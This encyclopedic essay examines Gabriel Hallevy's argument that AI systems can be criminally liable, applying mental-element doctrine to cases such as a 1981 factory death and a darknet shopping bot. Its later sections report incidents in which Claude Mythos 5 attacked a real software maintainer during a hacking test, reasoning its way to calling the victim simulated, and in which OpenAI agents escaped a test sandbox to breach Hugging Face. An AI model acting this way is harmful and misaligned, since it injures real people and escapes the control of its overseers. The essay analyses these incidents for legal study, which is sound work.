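# Gabriel Hallevy's "Dangerous Robots: Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Intelligence" (2018)

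## The paper and the work it came from

"Dangerous Robots: Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Intelligence" is a 2018 paper by Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law. He compares artificial with human intelligence and argues that criminal law can control dangerous robots. Hallevy posted the paper on SSRN, an online archive where scholars share their work, and a Korean version appeared that year in a South Korean collection called *Dangerous Ideas*. When a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, courts have to find an offender or accept that there is none. The obvious candidates are the programmer, the manufacturer and the user. Hallevy has maintained since 2010 that the machine itself can sometimes be the offender under existing criminal law.

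Only this outline of the 2018 paper was available, so the reasoning below comes from Hallevy's other writings, each named where it is used. The paper's own reasoning may differ.

Hallevy teaches law at Ono Academic College, near Tel Aviv. The college's *Professor Gabriel Hallevy Short CV* (2019) lists a doctorate from the University of Haifa in 2007, a full professorship in 2013 and about twenty courses. One of the courses is on corporation law, and his case for treating machines as offenders relies on the corporation as a precedent. Another is on derivative criminal liability, the law on accomplices and others whose guilt depends on a crime that someone else carries out, which he uses for much of his analysis of the humans around the machine.

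### Thinking machines and human minds

The argument goes back to two articles Hallevy published in American law journals in 2010. In the first, *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, in the Akron Intellectual Property Journal, Hallevy asks whether the growing intelligence of "AI entities" brings them under legal social control like any other legal entity. An AI entity is an artificial system, with or without a body, considered as a possible offender. Legal social control is the use of law, especially criminal punishment, to keep conduct within limits a society accepts.

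Müslüm Fincan, a Turkish lawyer, later translated the Akron article with Hallevy's consent, as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018). In the article, Hallevy sees no significant difference between a computer used only as a tool and a screwdriver, a car or a telephone. As computers grew more complex, people began to say that they "think" for us. A machine that "thinks" in this sense carries out calculations that a programmer has set for it. On Hallevy's account, the legal problem begins when a machine actually thinks.

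Hallevy borrows a list of five attributes of intelligence from a 1987 article by Roger Schank, an AI researcher. The first is communication, because the easier it is to communicate with something, the more intelligent it seems. People can communicate with a dog, but not about Einstein's theory of relativity, which they can discuss even with a small child if they use terms the child can grasp. An intelligent entity should also have some knowledge of itself. It should know about the outside world, learn about it and use what it has learned, and it should act to reach goals. The last attribute is creativity, by which Hallevy means the ability to try something else when the first attempt fails. For example, a fly that wants to leave a room keeps hitting the same window pane, while a robot with artificial intelligence that hits the window will try the door.

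According to the Akron article, most AI entities have all five attributes by definition. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on which systems one agrees to call artificial intelligence. Some of the attributes are also easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair leg and finds another way round counts as creative, though few people would have it in mind when they compare machines with human beings. Hallevy knows that critics call "thinking machine" a contradiction in terms because they believe machines built on cold logic can never be as creative or insightful as people. The five attributes do not really answer these critics, who doubt that anything like human insight lies behind the behaviour the attributes describe.

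The comparison favours the machine on some points. Designers can make a robot faster and stronger than a person, its software can carry out many complex calculations at once, and it can learn from experience. As an example of a system that goes beyond the five attributes, Hallevy cites a November 2009 announcement in which scientists from IBM and elsewhere said they had created an algorithm with the thinking abilities of a cat. Such abilities would still fall well short of a human defendant's, but the legal argument does not depend on machines equalling people, only on their having the few specific capacities that criminal law requires.

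### Why danger leads to criminal law

Hallevy's second article of 2010, *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, appeared in a Syracuse University law and technology journal. In it, Hallevy asks whether AI robots could become dangerous and answers, "Unfortunately, they already are." The Akron article opens with the evidence for this, the death of a Japanese factory worker in 1981. The argument requires that the robot selected the harmful act in some sense, since a press or a conveyor belt can also kill. In Hallevy's account, the robot wrongly identified the worker as a threat to its task and worked out how to remove him.

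One response to such a danger is to build safety rules into the machine. Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, imagined three in *I, Robot* (1950). A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first rule, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Hallevy finds the rules contradictory when people's interests clash. Somebody may order a robot to injure one person for the good of another. A police robot may have orders to arrest a suspect who resists. A doctor may insist that an operation is for a patient's own good and order a medical robot to perform it even though the patient refuses. Asimov's rules also cover only robots, not AI systems without bodies.

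Hallevy therefore sees the real question as which legal or ethical rules are right and who decides. Societies have faced the same question about human beings and invented criminal law to deal with it. Hallevy calls criminal law the most powerful form of legal social control in modern civilisation.

This argument has some merit. Criminal law already has rules for human police officers and surgeons. An officer may use reasonable force to make a lawful arrest, and a surgeon may not, as a rule, operate on a competent adult who refuses. A legislature that wanted the same limits for robots could build on these rules. But it could also write the limits into safety regulations for the people who build and run the machines, and punish those people for breaking them. The Asimov cases show that somebody with authority has to settle the rules, but not whether a machine should ever be tried for a crime.

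In the Akron article, Hallevy also writes that people fear AI entities mostly because the law, and criminal law in particular, does not apply to them. He compares this with an earlier fear of corporations, which subsided considerably once corporations came under criminal and corporate law. He gives little evidence that this is why people fear AI. His notes cite films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Matrix* trilogy, which may have heightened the anxiety, but no survey. Tigers are also outside the criminal law, but people fear them because they can injure and kill. If people fear robots for what robots can physically do, changing the robots' legal status will reassure them only if it changes what the robots do.

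### The two elements of a crime

Hallevy presents criminal liability as requiring two elements. The first is the external element, or *actus reus*: the act, omission or result that the law forbids, together with any circumstances that the offence specifies. The second is the mental element, or *mens rea*, such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Schultz (2025) describes the two as the basic components of crime in most countries. Maffei (2026), in *Metaphysics of the Guilty Mind*, traces the idea to the Latin maxim "an act is not culpable unless the mind is guilty", which most modern legal systems contain in some form.

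Suppose a woman leaves a restaurant with another guest's black coat because it looks exactly like her own, and she notices the mistake only when she gets home. She has taken someone else's property, which is the external element of theft, but she did not know the coat was another person's and did not intend to steal, so the mental element is missing and she has not committed theft. If she had seen the other guest's name in the collar, liked the coat better than her own and walked out with it, her movements would have been the same, but she would have committed theft. If she had only planned to take the coat and then gone home without it, she would have had the guilty intention but still would not have stolen anything.

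The mental element comes in grades. Hallevy puts knowledge at the top, and some offences require a specific intention as well. Recklessness, which means knowingly running an unjustified risk, usually ranks lower. Negligence, which means failing to behave as a reasonable person would, is lower again. At the bottom are strict liability offences such as speeding, for which the prosecution does not have to prove any intention to offend. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) says that, on Hallevy's reasoning, criminal law could well treat the driving software as the offender when a self-driving car speeds. The grades matter to the dispute about robots because the lower the grade, the less a court has to find out about what goes on inside the machine.

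Hallevy's argument depends most on the premise that criminal liability requires only the two elements, whether the candidate is a human being, a corporation or an AI entity. A candidate's other abilities make no difference. He illustrates this with two animals. A spider can move and therefore bite, but its bite is not a crime because it cannot form a mental element. A parrot can repeat an insult it has heard, but it cannot have the state of mind that defamation requires. An AI entity that had both elements would differ from the spider and the parrot in the only respect relevant to criminal liability.

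If one grants this premise, the question about robots becomes narrow and almost technical, because liability follows once the act and the mental state are established. The premise is also where a critic has most reason to object. The law excuses small children and many people with severe mental illness, even though a child can intend to take a toy. One explanation is that criminal law presupposes a person who can understand blame. Hallevy treats such matters as defences, which are considered only after the two elements are established, and not as part of what makes someone a possible offender. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* discusses the odd question that results, whether a malfunctioning program could plead something like insanity.

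### The works from 2010 to 2019

Hallevy widened and narrowed the same argument several times in his publications on AI. The Akron article of 2010 proposed three models of liability, under which the offender may be a human who uses the machine as an instrument, a human who should have foreseen the machine's crime, or the machine itself. The Syracuse article of the same year was about which laws or ethics should govern robots and who has the authority to decide. *When Robots Kill* (2013), written for the wider public as well as lawyers, covered only homicide involving robots with bodies. *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015) extended the argument to all types of advanced AI system and all types of offence, whether the machine is the perpetrator, an accomplice or an instrument. *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019),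 a 16-page SSRN paper, returned to the three models and drew openly on the earlier research.

In the preface to the 2015 book, Hallevy writes that perhaps the law should impose no criminal liability on machines, at least for now, but that if the basic definitions of criminal law stay as they are, "this odd consequence is inevitable". The claim is conditional on those definitions, so a reader who finds the consequence absurd can treat it as a reason to change them. In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a survey of the scholarly debate, Giannini places Hallevy among the "expansionists" and labels him the AI "Believer", which fits the three models better than the preface.

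The 2018 paper's outline has three themes, all of which were in the 2010 articles: the comparison of artificial with human intelligence, the danger of robots, and criminal law as the means of control. The visible additions are a Korean readership and a change of emphasis. The danger and the comparison of intelligences are now in the title, where the Akron article had criminal liability.

The emphasis affects what Hallevy has to prove. One can test whether criminal law *applies* to a robot by reading statutes and checking whether a machine fits their definitions, but for the law to *control* a robot, a conviction would have to make the machine, or the people behind it, behave differently afterwards. Hallevy acknowledged part of this difficulty as early as the Akron article, where he asks how an AI entity could serve a prison sentence or pay a fine, and says that liability has no practical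 use until the law has punishments that work on machines.

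## Whether a machine can have a guilty mind

A robot can supply the external element of a crime by moving an arm or sending a payment, but the mental element is harder. The five attributes of intelligence in Hallevy's Akron article do not settle the matter, because no offence requires the offender to be creative or easy to talk to. Hallevy's 2013 book, *When Robots Kill*, separates the question of guilt from the long effort to build a *machina sapiens*, a machine that thinks as people do. According to Charney's review of the book, *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, Hallevy accepts that nobody may ever build a machine that fully imitates the human mind. He argues that a machine can still be criminally liable if it acts under its own agency and is not merely somebody's tool.

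This follows from his premise that only the two elements of an offence count. The point hardly ever matters for human defendants, since almost anyone who can intend a theft also has the rest of a human mind. But a machine might have the one or two capacities that a particular offence requires while lacking nearly everything else people associate with a mind.

Charney objects that Hallevy does not clearly summarize the minimum capabilities a machine needs. Hallevy calls the machines that qualify "strong AI" and leaves readers to work out what the term means. He could reply that no general minimum is necessary because each offence sets its own, so a machine might be capable of negligence but not of fraud. That is partly right, but a judge would still have to know what counts as awareness in a machine, and the word "strong" does not help with that.

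Charney also objects that Hallevy writes as though the framework fitted existing technology, when the AI of the time was too weak to have the awareness and volition he describes. The preface to the 2015 book contains a partial answer, where Hallevy says that the theory covers "both fully operational and planned systems". The theory therefore does not depend on what machines could do in 2013.

AI has also advanced a long way since the 2018 paper. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". The proof makes it much harder to argue that machines built on cold logic could never match human insight. But it bears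 more on the comparison of intelligences than on guilt, because a system can prove a theorem without knowing whose coat it is taking.

### Knowledge, intent and negligence in machine terms

Hallevy organises the 2015 book around the mental elements. He divides general intent into cognition and volition, roughly knowing and willing, and considers whether AI technology can meet each. He then does the same for negligence and strict liability. Charney reports that in Hallevy's scheme even these two require the offender to be capable of awareness, whether or not the offender was aware at the time.

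Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, use the same division into cognition and volition, citing Hallevy's 2013 book, and add their own detailed account of what each could mean in a machine. They start from the idea that people are aware of a fact when they take in data about it and form an overall picture. They break this into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they amount to, and projecting what will happen next. A self-driving car perceives through its cameras and laser sensors, and comprehends by combining what they detect with patterns in its memory. Their example of projection is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which reviewed its possible moves, the opponent's likely replies and its own possible answers. They accept that machines and people process information differently, but regard these as different ways of carrying out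 the same functions.

For intent, they use a model of rational action that builds on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. In this model, an agent's beliefs are its information about the world, and its desires are the results it would like to bring about, which may conflict. Its intentions are the plans it has committed to after weighing the two. Suppose somebody tells a bot to buy a music track at the lowest price it can find within 15 minutes. After searching, the bot forms the belief that one seller has the best price and the intention to buy from that seller. Engineers have built systems that store beliefs, goals and plans separately, and in such a system one could in principle look up what the machine intended.

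Lagioia and Sartor show why mental states matter with the example of a medical robot whose patient dies after treatment. In one version, the robot follows the standard protocol and has no record of the patient's allergy. In the other, it has the allergy on record, calculates that the drug will kill the patient, and gives it anyway to avoid paying for expensive care. The robot's movements might be identical in both versions, but if a nurse had done the same, only the second case would be homicide. Even someone who thinks a robot cannot really "know" anything has a reason to treat the two robots differently, since the second will probably look for other patients whose deaths would save money.

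Lagioia and Sartor do not give a comparable machine version of negligence, but one follows from the requirement that Charney reports. A machine would be negligent if it could have become aware of a risk but did not, and fell below a reasonable standard as a result. A delivery robot that reverses into a child without checking its rear camera might be negligent. If the robot had no rear camera, it would not be negligent, although its manufacturer might be. Courts measure people against a reasonable person, but it is not obvious whether they should measure a robot against a careful human driver or a well-designed robot.

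If only the two elements count, as Hallevy assumes, feelings matter only when the definition of an offence includes them. Someone who kills for money and someone who kills out of jealousy can both be guilty of murder, because both intended to kill. A few offences do depend on an attitude, such as assaults that the law punishes more heavily when the attacker shows racial hostility. A machine without hostility could not commit the aggravated offence, but it might still commit the basic one.

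Moral understanding is more controversial. Lagioia and Sartor think that, besides the two elements, an offender must be responsive to reasons. They compare a purely calculating machine to a "partial psychopath", a person who understands facts, rules and penalties but does not feel that harming others is wrong. Some scholars argue that such people should not face criminal punishment, but the law generally holds them responsible, and Lagioia and Sartor conclude that an AI system would not need moral motivation either. This supports Hallevy's position, since the law already convicts some people who lack the feelings that critics find missing in machines. The support is limited, because a human psychopath usually understands what a penalty would mean for his own life.

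### The Random Darknet Shopper

Lagioia and Sartor apply their analysis to a real bot, the Random Darknet Shopper. In 2014 a group of artists programmed it to make one random purchase a week from a marketplace on a hidden part of the internet, with a budget of $100 in Bitcoin. Its purchases included fake designer jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills. The artists exhibited the purchases in Zurich. The public prosecutor in St. Gallen confiscated the pills and the bot, but three months later dropped the charges and returned the bot. The prosecutor reasoned that the public interest in the questions the artwork raised justified possessing and exhibiting the drugs.

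Buying illegal drugs is an offence that requires intent. The bot made the purchase, which satisfies the external element, but the mental element is much more doubtful. A random choice from a list is not a decision to buy ecstasy, and a bot could complete the order without any information about what ecstasy is or whether it is legal. In Hallevy's terms, the actual Shopper looks more like the parrot that repeats an insult than a drug buyer.

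Lagioia and Sartor therefore vary the facts in five scenarios. In two of them, the artists intend the bot to commit a crime. The bot is an innocent instrument in the one where it has no mental element, and it and the artists would look like accomplices in the one where it does. In a third, the artists take an unreasonable risk by releasing the bot in such a market. In a fourth, they plan a drug purchase but the bot buys weapons. In the fifth, the bot commits the crime although no human intended it or was reckless. If the bot knows what it is buying and chooses to buy it, only the bot has a guilty mind.

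This last scenario suits Hallevy best, but Lagioia and Sartor still would not convict the bot. They hold that it also needs legal personhood, which here means that criminal law imposes duties on it and attaches sanctions to them. Hallevy's premise allows no further condition. He could reply that a prohibition applies to anything capable of both elements unless lawmakers exclude it. That reply is hard to reconcile with statutes that begin with words like "a person who", and Lagioia and Sartor insist that liability depends on the law in force.

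### The attack in the July 2026 test

The Shopper was too simple to be a hard test of whether a machine can have a guilty mind. A much more capable system provided a harder one in July 2026, during an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, to hack into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and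 created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute says the incident caused no real-world harm.

Intent is the easiest of Hallevy's mental elements to find here, because the model pursued one result through several coordinated steps. Intent matters even though no harm resulted, since criminal law also punishes attempts, as Lagioia and Sartor point out. They list three ways of proving what a machine intended: inspecting its internal workings, relying on its own reports, or presuming that it intended the likely consequences of what it did with full awareness. Mythos 5 has no store of plans for an investigator to read, so most of the evidence comes from its behaviour and the reasoning it wrote while working. Both indicate that it was trying to get the malicious code accepted.

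Knowledge is a harder question, because during the attack Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas" in the exercise. This resembles the case of the woman who takes another guest's coat, believing it is her own. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, punishes unauthorised access to a computer only if the person knows it is unauthorised. A defendant who really believed the maintainer was a character in an authorised exercise would have a defence to that charge.

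Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much this belief mattered. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They had the model continue from this summary in a simulated environment. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed. After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

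If a defendant said that an act would hurt a real person and then did it, a prosecutor could use that statement as strong evidence of a guilty mind. However, Mythos 5 gave its answers in separate questioning, mostly after the researchers had added facts that were not in the original summary. The answers are therefore good evidence of how the model behaves when it has the relevant information, but weaker evidence of what it knew in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers were unsure, at the time of the first reports, when the model understood that its actions were real.

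It is also unclear what the model knew in the replays. Lagioia and Sartor count an internal state as a belief about a situation if the system adopts it because of that situation and it helps the system behave as the situation requires. Mythos 5's answers changed with the evidence, but its conduct did not. One explanation is that the information played no part in its decisions during the task, which suggests that the mental element was missing. Another is that the information did play a part but the model gave the harm too little weight, which suggests a guilty mind. A contract killer also acts no differently on learning that the victim is a real person. The attack rate alone cannot show which explanation is right.

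The model's reasoning provides some evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is finishing the task, though they are not confident because they lacked details of the model's training.

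Courts in many countries treat people as knowing a fact if they suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. Motivated reasoning comes close to this, but a bias in how a model handles evidence is not necessarily a deliberate choice to stay ignorant. Recklessness fits better, at least in some runs. In one replay, Mythos 5 noted that a real user was active in an online discussion it was considering tampering with, then called the set-up "presumably staged". Somebody who sees that a person may be real and carries on anyway is knowingly taking a risk. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. For the rest, the written record supports negligence at most.

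Whether it was negligence depends on the standard of comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Anthropic's Opus 5 did so in 1% and its Opus 5.5 never did. The better-behaved models are an uncertain measure of a reasonable machine. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they would act as intended), which may be why they held back. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also never delivered an attack, but mainly because it ran into or expected practical obstacles, which is not enough to meet the standard of a reasonable person.

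The circumstances also matter to the standard. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A person who relied on such an assurance would have a fairly good excuse, at least until there were clear signs that it was false. Mythos 5 had a weaker excuse in the institute's test, because it reached its conclusion about the maintainer largely through its own bad arguments.

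When Järviniemi and colleagues combined the 16 pieces of information with an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 samples. A direct order usually stopped the model, while facts about who would suffer had not. This is a thin form of the responsiveness to reasons that Lagioia and Sartor require, closer to obeying a supervisor than to understanding why the act is wrong. These results come from simulated hacking exercises and may not carry over to other work. Hallevy could answer that they affect neither the external nor the mental element. His 2015 book covers "negative fault elements" in a separate, later chapter, and a defect in the model's capacity to respond to reasons would belong there, as a possible defence.

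## Who answers when a robot kills

Even if a machine can have a guilty mind, a criminal court may not be the best place to deal with the harm it does. In the 2019 paper on the three models, Hallevy writes that human societies deal with breaches of legal order through criminal law. People designed this system for people, he writes, but humans are no longer the only ones who commit offences. He also believes that people fear robots mostly because the law does not apply to them. If he is right on both points, bringing robots under criminal law would address both the danger and the fear.

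The claim about how societies respond to broken rules is too broad. A builder who ignores a contract pays damages, and a restaurant with a filthy kitchen may lose its licence. When software injures someone, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, the injured person usually brings a civil claim for negligence rather than the state prosecuting. That person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Other civil rules are stricter. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points to Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species pay for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. Krook suggests a similar law for AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision.

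Hallevy's claim that machines now commit offences is ambiguous. In his 2019 abstract, he also refers to offences committed "through" AI systems, which would fit a person using a machine as a tool. Machines certainly cause the kinds of harm that criminal law forbids. But the direct liability model is meant to establish whether they commit crimes, so the claim that they do cannot also be a reason for adopting the model.

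One recent official reaction suggests that the fear of robots has a cause other than their legal status. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, after its AI agents broke into another firm's systems. The concern in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) is how AI firms control their powerful systems, and making the agents subject to criminal law would not obviously relieve it.

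Unlike a civil claim, a criminal conviction condemns what the offender did, and the state brings the case, so a victim who cannot afford lawyers does not have to pursue a large company alone. These are reasons to prosecute careless people and companies, but they do not show that the machine should be prosecuted as well.

### The death of Kenji Urada

The victim in Hallevy's main example, the factory death of 1981, was a 37-year-old worker at a Japanese motorcycle plant. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022) retell the story from the Akron article in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy’s Models of Criminal Liability*. In their retelling, the robot mistook the man for a threat and calculated that the most efficient way to eliminate him was to push him into a nearby machine. It pushed him with its hydraulic arm, killing him instantly, and went back to work. The two Nigerian lawyers, citing Hallevy, call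 this a "cold blooded, premeditated murder". Hallevy himself quotes the story from an earlier source.

The year and the country match the death of Kenji Urada, but *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written in Blood* describes a much more ordinary accident. Urada, a maintenance worker, was trying to fix a robotic arm. Unhooking the plant's safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but for some reason he climbed over the fence instead. He accidentally activated the arm while it was in manual mode, and it crushed him. Investigators found that his colleagues did not know the controls well enough to switch the robot off.

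In this account Urada himself set the arm moving, so the robot did not judge anyone to be a threat or choose a way to kill. The robot's return to work proves little, since a machine that repeats a programmed movement will do that whatever has happened. The second account comes from a popular history, not an investigator's report, but it is far easier to believe. Factory robots in 1981 mostly repeated movements that people had taught them, and they could not recognise a worker as an obstacle to a mission.

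Hallevy's argument depends on a robot having selected a harmful act, and an accident of this kind does not show that. His version is still useful as a hypothetical case, and the two versions lead to quite different results under his models.

### The three models in the factory

The perpetration-by-another model treats the machine as an innocent instrument, as the law already treats some people. Krook cites an old English case in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, unaware of the poison, passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, but the wife was not. In Hallevy's examples with machines, as Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam report them, a programmer designs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night, and an owner orders a servant robot to assault any intruder. The robot's movements count as the human's own. The prosecution must prove that the human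 had the mental element of the offence and used the robot to carry it out.

That can be difficult if the defendant blames the machine. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* describes a British teenager, charged with an attack on a computer system, whose lawyer argued that malicious software had launched it from the boy's computer and then erased itself. The jury could not rule this out. Such a defence would be even more believable if the computer had been running an AI agent that could act on its own. In Urada's case, neither account suggests that anybody wanted him dead, so nobody would be liable under this model.

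The natural-probable-consequence model comes from the law on accomplices. When two people plan a burglary and one attacks the householder, the other may also be liable for the attack if it was a likely result of the plan. Hallevy extends the idea to programmers and users who planned no crime. In his example, a pilot sees a storm ahead and tries to turn back, but the automatic pilot treats this as a threat to the mission and kills him. The programmer did not intend or expect the death. The prosecution would have to prove that a reasonable programmer would have foreseen it, and any conviction would be for an offence of negligence.

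Liability is heavier for a programmer who planned a crime. Someone who programs a robot to rob a bank is liable for the robbery, and if the robot kills a person who resists, Hallevy would also hold the programmer responsible for manslaughter or murder. This is close to the traditional rule, but the autopilot example departs from it. Under US law, as *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* points out, an accomplice must have known that some criminal scheme was under way. For a programmer with no such scheme, Hallevy's second model looks the same as ordinary criminal negligence.

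The likely defendant in the factory case depends on which account is true. In Hallevy's version it would be the programmer, who gave the robot a mission without forbidding it to harm people. In the other version it would be the employer, as the robot's user. A prosecutor would have to show that a reasonable employer would have expected workers to go inside the fence with the power on, and that better precautions would have saved Urada. The colleagues' ignorance of the controls is good evidence of carelessness, but the employer had installed a fence that would have prevented the death if Urada had unhooked it, which is good evidence for the defence. The result might depend on whether workers often climbed over the fence and whether anyone could have stopped the arm in time.

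Under the direct liability model, the robot is the offender. Its arm moves in both versions, so its guilt depends on the mental element. In Hallevy's version, the robot chose a way to eliminate the man, which would be strong evidence of intent. In the other version, there is no mental element of any kind, so the robot is not guilty.

Hallevy allows courts to apply more than one model to the same case. If the robot is a mere instrument, only the human is liable. If the robot also has the mental element, it is liable in addition to the programmer or user, and its guilt does not reduce theirs. Two models can even apply to the same defendant. An AI system that programs another to commit a crime, for example, would be directly liable as the perpetrator behind an innocent instrument. Hallevy aims to make it much harder for anyone to escape liability when people and machines act together. But combining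 the models cannot supply a mental element that is missing under each of them. On the more believable account of Urada's death, the employer is the only possible offender under the models.

Safety rules would probably have done more for Urada than any of the three. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes a similar death in the United States, in which a robot pinned a die-cast operator. Colleagues had seen the man inside the robot's range before and had warned him. The report recommends fences with interlocking gates instead of rails, as well as training and supervision. Urada's plant already had a fence of roughly this kind, so equipment alone is not enough. Criminal law may have a place in punishing employers who neglect training and supervision, which does not require convicting the robot.

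### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hallevy's theory fits a more recent case better. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental AI agents in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face said they seemed to be looking for the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, thought in August 2026 that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

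Hallevy imagined a similar case in 2010, in which a program meant to protect a computer from online threats decides after a few days that the best method is to enter websites it considers dangerous and destroy software there. He used it to illustrate the natural-probable-consequence model, which at first sight also fits the Hugging Face case. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that OpenAI had told the agents to hack but not to leave the test or break into another company, so the perpetration-by-another model does not fit. That model could apply if an employee had secretly aimed the agents at Hugging Face.

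The natural-probable-consequence model is hard to apply here because laws against computer intrusion usually require knowledge, as Britain's does, whereas many countries have an offence of killing someone through negligence. Even serious carelessness by OpenAI's staff would not amount to knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* suggests that crimes requiring knowledge may be impossible to prosecute under this model when the program had a lawful purpose. The heavier version of the model does not help, since a company that tests hacking skills on its own systems is not planning a crime. To cover the case, a legislature would probably have to create a new offence, such as negligently losing control of an AI agent.

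That leaves direct liability. Hundreds of agents coordinated their actions over days, which is good evidence that they intended to get in. Establishing whether they knew they had no permission is as hard as it was for Mythos 5. A prosecutor would also have to decide whom to charge, because it is not clear whether 700 agents running on a few versions of the same software are 700 offenders or one.

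California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company instead. In a civil suit filed on November 16, 2026, he accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of unfair business practices and public nuisance. No machine is a defendant. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and describes the break-in as "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". He calls it "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test systems it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says the company removes safeguards from its systems while experimenting on them, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times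 during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

Bonta still has to prove his allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesman Drew Pusateri objects that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This reply could help OpenAI, which may not have been careless by industry standards if its precautions were as good as everyone else's. Krook notes that English negligence law protects professionals who follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, provided the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. But the reply could also hurt OpenAI, because a danger that every major lab has identified is hard to describe as unforeseeable.

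Bonta does not have to show that any agent had a guilty mind. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he complains of. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests AI could cost the company far more. Such an order would also control future conduct more directly than a verdict on what the agents did in July.

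### When no human meets the definition

Hallevy's best argument for convicting machines is that otherwise some crimes may have no offender. Krook examines this possibility through five scenarios in which AI agents hire people through online job platforms. In one, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people for the physical work. In another, the user deliberately gets an agent to help with a bank robbery. The others involve a user nobody can identify, a group of users with no clear leader, and a chain of agents that give orders to further agents.

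Krook asks whether the user, agent, developer and tasker would each be liable in each scenario, mainly under UK law. In only one of the 20 outcomes is the party clearly liable, and that is the user who plans the bank robbery. Ten outcomes depend on a person's knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine the party is not liable.

Each of the nine negative outcomes is a result for one party in one scenario, so they are not nine crimes for which nobody is liable. Five are for the AI agent, which Krook treats as incapable of liability in every scenario because it lacks legal personhood and a mind. The bank robbery accounts for one of the nine even though its human planner is guilty. Excluding the agent, only four of 15 outcomes are negative.

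The pyramid scheme is the hardest case because it may leave nobody liable. The user wanted money but not a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the taskers may have thought they were doing ordinary work. Hallevy's approach would let a court convict the AI agent itself if it had the mental element of the offence. Krook rejects this as impractical and would extend human liability instead. Krook would make developers strictly liable when their agents create risks to society as a whole, and users and taskers strictly liable when they take commonly known risks. Krook would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards.

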